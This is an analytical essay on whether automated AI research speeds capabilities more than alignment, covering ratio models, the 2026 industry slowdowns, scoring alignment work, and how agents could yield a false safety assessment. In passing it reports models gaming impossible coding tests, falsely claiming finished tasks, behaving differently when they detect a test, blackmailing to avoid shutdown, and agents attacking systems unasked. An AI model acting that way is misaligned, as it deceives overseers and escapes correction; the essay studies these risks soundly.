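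The same reasoning applies to a single research project. Transformer's estimate for 2025 implies a field of about 600 full-time researchers. If a project brings dangerous systems forward by one week, the field loses 600 researcher-weeks, or about 138 researcher-months, and the project must contribute more than that to alignment to help overall. A team of five working for a year puts in 60 researcher-months, so each member would have to be 2.3 times as productive as the average researcher to make up for the lost week. If the project brings dangerous systems forward by only a day, the loss is about 20 researcher-months.

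Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* takes a related approach, limiting how much AGI knowledge a project may produce per unit of safety knowledge. Such a limit depends on the units. Two units of alignment for each unit of capabilities could be a very good ratio or a very bad one, depending on how much of each kind of work remains.

For most projects the loss is probably far smaller than 138 researcher-months. If there are 30,000 capabilities researchers who all contribute equally, each one brings the date forward by about 18 minutes per year of work. A field of 600 alignment researchers then loses about one week of one person's time. An alignment researcher who accidentally contributed as much to capabilities would still do far more good than harm.

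But contributions are very unequal. Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI made him one of the hundred people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not one of the top ten. Soares thinks that unusual research directions rarely shorten the time to AGI, but shorten it a lot when they do. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular project. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* points out that whether research does good on balance also depends on what other research it makes possible.

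The harm from losing a week also depends on which week the field loses. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that waking the world up to AI a week earlier did no major harm, because people did so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. Transformer estimates that the field had about 100 researchers in that period, so a week of their work amounts to 23 researcher-months. Christiano's argument assumes that safety work grows in response to AI progress, so that an early advance removes a week from the quiet period and leaves the later, busier period as long as before. If the field grows at its own pace, an early advance removes a week from the end, when the field is largest. If automated researchers are then doing Leike's "thousands of years" of work every week, losing one week would mean losing at least 1,000 researcher-years.

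People can easily fool themselves when they apply the test to their own work. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* describes researchers who are confident they can improve AI's reasoning for safety purposes because companies have neglected the problem. When asked whether this will speed up capabilities, the same researchers say companies have invested so much that no easy gains remain. These claims contradict each other if the same reasoning skills serve both fields. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts a similar problem inside AI companies, where people who can't find a project with a good ratio will often settle for one that is just good enough to justify to their acquaintances.

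### What laws and public debate lose

People outside alignment research also need time: legislators to write rules, engineers to develop ways to check what other countries are doing with their AI chips, and campaigners to argue for a pause. This is why *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from how far away they are. If many efforts to reduce the risk are already under way, a later date lets them get further, even if the order stays the same. A speed-up with a equal to c looks neutral in the ratio model, but it still leaves these efforts less time.

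*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a harmful technology that can become safe at some rate per year as people develop laws and technical protections. This rate may fall as the technology spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that institutions become ready for dangerous AI at a constant rate of 0.2 per year. The chance that they are ready after t years is then 1 − e^(−0.2t), which is 63 per cent after five years, 49 per cent after 3.3 years and 22 per cent after 1.25 years. Even the speed-up that allowed alignment researchers to finish 1,000 researcher-years of work reduces this chance from 63 to 49 per cent.

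AI could help with some of this work too. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour in more capable systems might persuade governments to act sooner. But *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* doubts that AI would help campaigners for a pause, because the companies will have the most computing power and the best models, and can use them to lobby against it. Negotiations between countries may be especially hard to speed up. Bostrom considered broad agreement among states slow and difficult to reach, and often impossible.

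Delay also has risks. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help people deal with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year before advanced AI may still reduce the total risk, since AI is probably the most dangerous of the new technologies. But as alignment research reaches diminishing returns, each further year reduces the risk from AI by less, while the danger from other technologies continues. The paper concludes that a delay of hundreds of years would probably be unwise. This is a weak objection to keeping a few more weeks or years before advanced AI while important alignment work remains unfinished.

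### Spending a lead on alignment

The ratio model assumes that alignment and capabilities research speed up together. Lukas Finnveden, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, modelled a cautious group that uses automation for capabilities first and for alignment later. The group is a coalition of companies or countries that is X months ahead of its rivals. It keeps this lead until further progress would create a serious risk of AI taking over. It then stops capabilities research and spends the X months on automated alignment research while its rivals catch up.

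Finnveden imagined a language model that the coalition had trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. The same chips could run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens (word fragments) per second. He assumed that 100 tokens would achieve as much as one second of a human researcher's work, and that each automated researcher would consist of ten parallel streams of 50 tokens per second.

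Such a researcher does five seconds of human work every second, producing 500 tokens. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of work in a month. The chips can run 40,000 of them (20 million divided by 500). Finnveden's figure is 15,000, apparently because he left the longer working day out of one step. With 40,000, each month of lead yields 600,000 researcher-months, or 50,000 researcher-years.

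That is over fifty times the 900 researcher-years in the earlier example, so the amount of work is no longer the problem, but serial work still limits what a short lead can achieve. A month of lead allows 15 months of serial work, so a four-year chain takes 3.2 months and one of Soares's 25-year pieces takes 20 months. Finnveden says he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens for each second of human work. If the figure is 1,000 and the number of streams stays the same, the four-year chain takes 32 months.

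These times are also optimistic because they leave out the time people need to check the results. Experiments take time too, and they need some of the same chips as the automated researchers. Finnveden adds that the coalition can use only systems it is confident enough are safe, which may be less capable than the best systems that are in fact safe.

The coalition's lead may be shorter than it looks. If rivals are six months behind at today's pace and automation then makes their capabilities research four times as fast, they catch up in six weeks. If someone steals the coalition's model, the lead disappears at once, and the coalition will mainly have helped less cautious developers build superintelligence sooner. Keeping the model secret is also difficult, because the coalition may need to sell access to pay for training, and a product on the market can reveal how its developers made it. The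 coalition must also recognise when to stop. If it stops too early, its AI systems may be too weak to do much research, and if it stops too late, it will be relying on systems that are already dangerous.

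## The argument that automated research will arrive regardless

In the ratio model, alignment researchers might affect c, the speed-up of capabilities research. Many supporters of automated alignment research think these researchers barely affect it, because companies will automate ML research anyway. In their view, a safety team that prepares to use the same systems for alignment raises a and leaves c almost unchanged.

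Leike argued along these lines in his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. His argument has four premises:

1. AI models that can do ML research are coming, whoever builds them.
2. A single team that refuses to help build them will delay them very little.
3. Once they exist, they will mostly do capabilities research unless someone has worked out how to get trustworthy alignment research from them.
4. Working that out takes time.

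Alignment researchers should therefore start preparing now. Leike said explicitly that such models would come "whether OpenAI does it or not". He left the premises about capabilities work and preparation time implicit in his wish to be ready when they do.

### Preparing for automated researchers and building them

Leike's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said many people had read OpenAI's announcement as a plan to train a very good ML researcher. Leike told both Wiblin and Filan that this was not his team's job. He didn't think training one would help alignment more than other research, and he did not want to make it happen sooner. His team would only prepare to use such models for alignment research.

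The argument gives a team only limited reason to help build automated researchers. If the team's refusal would hardly delay them, its help would hardly speed them up either, so alignment would gain almost nothing from that help. A team that expects its work to produce automated researchers much sooner can't also assume that its contribution is small, as the argument requires.

Some preparation can be done with existing models. Leike described training a model to tell buggy code from clean code and asking a second copy of the same underlying model to list every bug it can find. If the first copy flags a program and the second doesn't list the bug, the model can detect a problem it isn't reporting. Researchers can measure how often this happens, and try to reduce it, before any model can do research on its own.

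Other preparation is harder to separate from building automated researchers, because a company could also give a capabilities problem to a group of agents like the one Wen and colleagues used.

### Arrival and the date of arrival

Even if automated research is certain to arrive, people may still be able to change when it does. Leike claimed only that it will arrive. He told Wiblin that he wanted to stay agnostic about the timing and that there might be all kinds of delays. Wiblin's summary was that there could be good reasons to delay the moment a bit, but that nobody could delay it forever.

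Leike's conclusion that a team should prepare for automated research requires only that it is likely to come within a few years, even if others could postpone it. Arguing that speeding up automation does no harm, or dismissing delay as an option, requires the stronger claim that automated research will arrive regardless. If the date can move, delay is another way to get time to prepare.

There is fairly good evidence that researchers expect automation to arrive. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers asked about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to developing leading models, and about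 an "intelligence explosion", in which AI builds better AI at an accelerating rate until the process no longer needs people.

Seventeen participants described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that do research autonomously. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, and 20 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the interviews. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

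The sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about 14 per cent agreed to take part. They found some through publications on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and others through referrals and contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. Some of the more sceptical participants said that companies have a reason to exaggerate their progress to investors. Field and colleagues do not claim a consensus among AI researchers.

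Events have since strengthened the argument that automated research will arrive regardless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

The interview participants said much less about whether anyone could change when automated research arrives. Several expected companies to press ahead because of their incentives. One professor thought that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them "by all means". A startup founder pointed out that holding a model back is expensive for companies that need to raise billions of dollars every year. These are predictions about companies' choices, which different incentives or laws could change.

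### How much difference each actor makes

Whether abstaining achieves little, as the argument assumes, depends heavily on who abstains. An outside non-profit may have twenty researchers, while the leading companies together do most of the work. The following estimates are rough and assume that everyone else continues at the same pace.

For the non-profit, a starting point is the estimate in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post from around 2023, that the world had plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers. For the companies, the best guide is how far apart they are. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

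| Who stays out | Rough delay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A non-profit with 20 researchers | 9 hours | An equal share of the work of 100,000 researchers over five years |
| A safety team in a laboratory | Days to weeks | Christiano's guesses about RLHF and ChatGPT |
| One leading US laboratory | At most a few months | The usual gap to the next US company |
| All US laboratories | Up to 6 to 12 months | The usual limit of their lead over Chinese models |
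| All laboratories everywhere | As long as they keep to it | Nobody is left to take over |

The premise easily holds for the non-profit. Nine hours is even an overestimate if chips, investment and experience with products also bring AI closer, as they surely do. One critic objected that if every alignment researcher reasoned like this, their small accelerations would quickly add up. But with equal shares, all 300 alignment researchers working full-time on capabilities for five years would bring the date forward by only five and a half days. The objection is stronger against the few people who contribute far more than average, many of whom work at the leading companies.

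Christiano's guesses about RLHF relied partly on the assumption that others would have developed it soon. The same critic answered that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure, so even an obvious idea could have waited. This seems fair about 2017, but it applies less to automated research in 2026, which several companies are pursuing openly. It may still apply to work that makes automated researchers trustworthy, which capabilities teams may need too. A safety team inside a laboratory works with the company's best models, and its colleagues can use its results at once.

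The premise is doubtful for a leading laboratory. Three months is a long time by the standards of the previous section, since a field of 600 people does 150 researcher-years of alignment work in that time. The real effect could be smaller than the gap to the next company, because if a laboratory closed, its staff and customers would move to rivals and speed them up. It could also be larger, because a leader sets the pace. In November, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy of leading in order to pull other companies towards safer practices in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while granting that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing induces others to race. He considers this a bad trade-off, because he thinks even the best safety practices on offer are inadequate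 and a company can also set an example from second place.

The premise is false for all laboratories together, because the wording "whoever builds them" presupposes that someone will, and the laboratories collectively determine whether anyone does. Whether the US companies could stop for longer than their lead over China depends on how Chinese companies would respond. thezvi thinks Amodei understates that lead, especially if Chinese companies had to advance the frontier themselves instead of following. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies are "very application oriented" and want to make money, not take over the world, but this is one person's impression from before the events of 2026.

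So Leike's argument is strongest for people who have the least influence over whether research is automated. It is a weak defence of a laboratory's decision to automate its own research, because the laboratory is helping to make automation inevitable.

### The claim that dual-use worries are overblown

A commenter on *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work*, a post criticising the plan to have AI solve alignment, applied the inevitability argument to dual-use research, meaning research that also helps capabilities. The commenter thought that the laboratories were already "full steam ahead" on automating AI research, so worries about dual use seemed overblown and automated alignment would lag behind. Too much worry, in this view, could even stop people from trying to give alignment an advantage.

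Whether this argument is right again depends on who makes it. When a company says that the companies are pushing ahead as fast as they can, it is describing its own decision. An independent group that builds a tool for checking AI-written research adds little to what the companies are doing. The post's author agreed that independent organisations were in a different position from the companies he had criticised, and saw useful work for them on AI-assisted interpretability.

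The post also argues that the plan's main impact may be to give people who advance capabilities a story to tell those who are worried. The estimates above don't include this effect. If the post is right, a safety team could bring dangerous systems closer without contributing any research to them, by making fast development look more acceptable to employees, investors or governments. This effect is hard to measure, and it would matter most at companies with a good reputation for safety.

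The commenter who thought dual-use worries were overblown also didn't want companies to decide when research is automated. He wanted people to force them to stop at some point in the process, and suggested a "Responsible Automation Policy" that would slow the move from training a model to using it internally.

### Whether a year's acceleration costs a year

Speeding up AI progress now may also bring the final date forward by less than the initial speedup. In 2023 Christiano found it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring the final date forward by only about half a year. Progress also depends on chips, investment, newly trained researchers and companies that build products. More impressive AI speeds these up too, but by less than a year, because they take time to develop.

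On this estimate, the world loses a year now and gets half a year back later. Christiano values the later time more, since he expects safety work to be most effective then. If a later year is worth twice as much as a present one, the gain offsets the loss. More generally, if speeding up by one year now brings the final date forward by k years, a later year has to be worth 1/(1 − k) present years to offset the loss. For k = 0.5 this is 2, and for k = 0.8 it is 5. If k is 1, none of the lost time is regained.

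Christiano thought that faster AI progress had probably turned from good to bad around the time of GPT-3, and that the half-year he expected to get back would offset much of the harm, but not all of it.

His critics argued that small early steps have large effects later because progress compounds. But compounding alone doesn't make the loss larger than the acceleration. Suppose AI capability doubles every year and becomes dangerous at 32 times today's level, five years from now. If a discovery doubles capability overnight, four years remain. The discovery contributes one year of progress and brings the danger one year closer, so k is 1. One participant sympathetic to the critics conceded this.

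That still counts against Christiano's estimate, because no time is recovered in this simple model. His half-year depends on the slower inputs delaying progress later. The sympathetic participant pointed out that impressive results can also attract money earlier and give people longer to build on them, which would speed up the slower inputs. And no one can be sure that the missing piece they supply isn't the last one needed for a dangerous system.

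The estimate fits automated research especially badly, because one of the slow inputs is training new human researchers, and automated researchers would replace them. Chips would still slow progress somewhat, as 11 participants in Field and colleagues' study suggested they might. If chips are the only remaining constraint, k is probably well above a half.

Christiano's and Amodei's reasoning both imply that time has also become more valuable since 2023. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He compared studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight into what goes wrong. An acceleration in 2026 therefore uses up some of the time Christiano wanted to lengthen.

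### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 several companies slowed parts of their work, which offers some evidence on whether people can choose when automated research arrives. In the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause after OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites.

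In his first essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time for alignment.

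Amodei's plan has three steps and shares its aim of "pacing the frontier" with an open letter of that name. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so that others could check that the companies were keeping their commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei noted that some kinds of agreement between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

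The four biggest AI laboratories responded by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the subject had been a primary topic at his company for weeks and promised to let in evaluators too, as Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026).

Agreement that the industry should slow down is weak evidence that it will. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and President Trump's opposition stood in the way. The White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. It still supported some forms of oversight, but these do not limit how fast companies may develop AI. According to Amodei, a White House accord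 with the companies later advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, and the US set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a bigger sacrifice on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

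A six-week delay is small compared with the year or two that Amodei wanted. How much it postpones the next advance also depends on Anthropic's rivals. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the advance arrives six weeks later than it would have. If Anthropic was only two weeks ahead, a rival gets there first and the advance arrives two weeks later. If Anthropic was behind, the date doesn't change.

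Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training or will see it begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that the date was pushed back. But Anthropic released new models in September and November as usual. It had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said it had probably lost a significant part of its lead as a result. Delaying a release slows automated research less than delaying training does, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own work.

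Half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only four expected public release. In that case outsiders might not know when automated research had arrived, let alone whether a company had slowed it down. Participants disagreed about fixed limits on automation, or "red lines". One company researcher thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", and others feared enforcement would require unacceptable surveillance. Almost all supported measures to make companies more transparent. Embedded evaluators are one such measure, but thezvi reports that companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

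These events show that companies can delay training when they want to, at least for weeks. But no company has stopped for years, and no government has required one to, so the events don't show that the industry can delay automated research for that long. Amodei still considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that AI has great benefits and can be built safely.

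Only the concern about authoritarian states depends on others continuing to develop AI, so thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If not, his objection to a pause doesn't rest on inevitability, and he would have to defend it by showing that companies can build AI safely.

### Whether prepared models will do alignment research

Preparation makes it possible for AI to do alignment research, but the company that owns the models still has to assign them to it. *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work* argues that most laboratories would use capable AI labour to rush ahead once they had it. Another commenter replied that a fair assessment of the plan should assume a company that is really trying and has some lead over its rivals. That assumption is reasonable for judging whether the plan could work, but it doesn't help someone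 decide whether to contribute to it now, since the result depends on what the companies will actually do.

Anthropic has begun to reserve some time for safety work. According to Tech Trenches, for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable, but may use it for alignment, security and safety research. This is a mild version of the "Responsible Automation Policy" that the commenter had suggested, and Amodei calls it an experiment. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

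If a company trained such a model every three months, a 14-day rule would reserve its newest model for safety work about 15 per cent of the time. Amodei wants Congress to require all leading laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days, which would raise that share to between 66 and 99 per cent. Companies could still use the previous model for capabilities research, so the rule would slow that research only to the extent that the newest model is better at it.

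## Whether capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research

Reserving the newest models for safety work helps only if they are good at it. If they are much better at capabilities research, c will exceed a, even at a company that divides the models' time equally between the two. Several researchers expect this, mainly because people can usually tell when capabilities research has worked but often can't tell when alignment research has.

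### Scores to train against

Developers can train a model for a task much more easily if a computer can check the result. Lermen argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (2026) that this favours capabilities research. An agent that has changed a model's training can test the model on a set of programming problems and count how many it solves. The model can't easily fake a high score, because its programs either pass the tests or fail them. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was about 20 per cent when the benchmark appeared in 2024. Several models had scored above 85 per cent by early 2026.

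Alignment researchers want models to be honest, to avoid seeking power and to accept correction. These properties are hard to define, let alone score. A few subfields, including interpretability, do have benchmarks. But researchers must answer some questions before they can score anything, such as what it means for a system to be aligned, or what it should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

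Failures in capabilities research are also easier to notice and do less harm. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that companies can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue, and later perhaps by the world's output of chips and electricity. When a new training method doesn't work, the company wastes some computing power and tries another. But Lermen warns that if an alignment method fails on a system far more capable than people, the system might stop its developers from retraining it or going back to an earlier model.

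Capabilities scores can be misleading too. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped using it to measure coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. But researchers discovered these flaws within two years, and they can replace a bad coding benchmark with a better one.

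An alignment score can also mislead because the model may notice the test and behave well only while it lasts. In about 1 per cent of the transcripts Lermen cites, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model mentioned that it was being tested. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, detected such awareness in 29 per cent, so researchers relying on what the model wrote would have missed most of it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation behind this awareness, the model's misaligned behaviour increased, but only modestly.

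Other evidence on this point is mixed. Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Phuong and colleagues concluded in 2025 that leading models did not yet show worrying levels of situational awareness. But Chaudhary and colleagues found that in openly available models, awareness of tests rises predictably with model size, so the problem will probably grow.

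The lack of scores matters more when agents write far more than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents writing 1,000 tokens per second each would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time could get through about 100 million words a day, or one ten-thousandth as much. If computing power keeps growing at its recent rate, that share will fall to about a millionth within four years. A capabilities team can skip most of the reading and look at the scores, but an alignment team can often check the work only by reading it or by having an AI overseer read and summarise it. Alignment research has yet to produce a trustworthy AI overseer.

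One forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to quantify the difference between the fields by rating five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, and combining these ratings with those of three AI models. The capabilities areas were rated easier to speed up, with an average of 6.45 against 5.21 for safety. Better feedback in capabilities research accounts for 1.2 points, nearly the whole gap. Several smaller factors, such as companies' incentives and the risk of sabotage by the AI, add another 1.1 points in favour of capabilities. Capabilities research loses about as much because it depends more on computing power, which extra AI labour can't replace.

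These ratings are guesses, so they mainly show how much the conclusion depends on feedback. Feedback on capabilities may also get worse. As one commenter on the forecast noted, an AI that can do tasks lasting a week or more takes a long time to test on tasks it finds difficult. Capabilities researchers will then need quicker substitutes for these tests, as alignment researchers already do.

### How honest agents could produce a false safety assessment

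People can misjudge what even good scores mean. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute warn of a misleading safety case and explain how such misjudgments could lead honest agents to produce one.

The company in their scenario wants an overall safety assessment, their broader term for a safety case. The assessment's estimate of the risk that the next agent is scheming has to be low and well calibrated. Agents and people produce the assessment in several stages.

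Alignment researchers first have to choose what to measure. They can't safely give a possibly hostile model real power to see what it does, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internals, and experiments on weaker models that they have deliberately made misaligned. Even if an AI agent runs such an experiment perfectly, someone must still decide how far a result from the weaker model applies to the stronger one.

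This decision is a fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't say exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Capabilities research has such tasks too, but its researchers can usually measure the property they want to improve.

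Next, the company trains its agents on people's judgements of their research. This removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training eliminates 75 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Reviewers now miss 20 of the remaining 25 errors, so the share they miss rises from 20 per cent to 80 per cent. They miss the same number as before, but they find so few that they may start to trust the agent too much. Further training could also make its errors more persuasive.

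Agents can also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test to the model. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle cues, so an agent's wording might reveal the test even if the file name doesn't.

Agents already make many errors, and seem to make more on harder tasks. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, the model tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could easily catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody judging a new argument about a future system would know the right answer in advance.

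The last stage is to combine the results, and the assessment can go wrong here even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same assumption about how agents behave.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the company starts with a 50 per cent probability that the agent is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose there is still a 10 per cent chance, after seeing the results, that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers reveal nothing. The probability is then

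0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

The true risk is about fifty times higher than the company thinks. The agents could never bring it below 5 per cent by writing more papers based on the same assumption, so the company would have to test that assumption.

A company may not know about such an assumption. Copies of one agent have the same weights and training data, their reviewers have similar biases, and papers borrow one another's methods. The company could ask an agent to pick a few key papers. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but the company would then have to trust the agent's choice.

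In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether" after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. In alignment, the company may discover its error only after it has released the agent, which by then may be helping to assess its successor.

People could prevent some of this by keeping the difficult judgements for themselves. Early in automation, they would still set the research directions and put the assessment together. The danger grows when agents begin to invent the metrics that other agents optimise, since any flaw in a metric carries over into all the later research. Agents also make small judgements throughout apparently clear-cut work, such as which behaviours to look for and which results to report.

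The mechanism is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often it would produce a false assessment, or whether human researchers would do better. They suggest experiments that could help answer these questions. In one, a team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would try to find the errors with the help of other agents.

They also doubt that existing methods can train agents to do these tasks well. A developer could train an agent on a similar task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it becomes good at designing new tests. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. Scalable oversight would instead break a difficult judgement into easier ones. Some of those would still be fuzzy, and no existing method is good at combining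 answers whose errors are related.

### Which parts of alignment already have usable measures

Leike accepts that nobody can yet reliably train models on hard fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he reports that his team at Anthropic worked on this problem for much of 2025 without much success. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has correct answers don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that help people reason don't help on those tasks. But he argues that automated researchers can do a lot of alignment work without solving this problem.

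Several areas of alignment research already have scores. One is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, much as people might have to supervise an AI smarter than they are. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 80 per cent when trained on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or three quarters of the gap. Researchers also use this measure, called "performance gap recovered", for scalable oversight and for getting a model to show its knowledge without human labels.

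To test the alignment of models already in use, Anthropic has one AI put the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can avoid only by harming people, and another AI judge what the model does. Control researchers, who try to limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, can have AI attackers try to get round their safeguards. In other areas, Leike suggests writing a detailed marking scheme and revising it whenever an automated researcher finds a way to exploit it.

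He gives some evidence that improving these scores has been useful. Anthropic's models did much better on the automated audits over six months of 2025. Simple changes to their training almost eliminated one kind of failure, which included blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic also found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of tests. After the company removed it, the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the model hiding its misalignment better. But this success may not last. According to figures Lermen collected, Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 per cent of audits, up from about 1 per cent for Opus 4.6.

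Leike also replies that research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth doing, takes up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Agents that do all the engineering would therefore save a lot of time even if people kept making these decisions. If taste takes 5 per cent of the time, for example, alignment research could go up to twenty times as fast. Agents could also compensate for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

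That would be a large gain, but well short of the 99 or 99.9 per cent automation that Leike wanted in 2023. The share of time a decision takes is also a poor measure of how much it matters, because a researcher can choose a bad direction in an afternoon and then spend a year on it. Repeating an experiment protects against chance results, but not against a mistaken assumption that every copy of the agent shares.

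A reader of *Alignment is not solved* raised a similar objection. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and a field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses this protection. The reader added that people can't check every small judgement in a long project. This is a good objection to handing over the research, but a weaker one to using agents for the engineering while people choose the questions and methods.

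### Comparisons with other sciences

Carlsmith covers more of alignment research by comparing it with other fields, and he distinguishes three ways to evaluate research. In what he calls "number go up" work, people look at a score. In normal science, such as biology, they also have to decide whether an experiment was informative and how to interpret it, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments or with mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can evaluate the work only by thinking and arguing about it before they have to rely on it.

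Much alignment research is normal science. For example, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and tested which auditing methods could find it. Such work has some advantages over biology, because researchers can copy a model, look inside it and repeat an experiment at computer speed. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments, although this could change if researchers have to compare different ways of training a large model from scratch.

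Companies want AI to do research in many sciences where no simple score exists, so they have a commercial reason to work out how to evaluate that research. Carlsmith finds some comfort in this, because alignment researchers could use the same methods. But he warns that a company might automate capabilities research first and biology only much later, when its systems are already dangerous. He also warns that an undetected error in a safety assessment could do far more damage than a failed training run.

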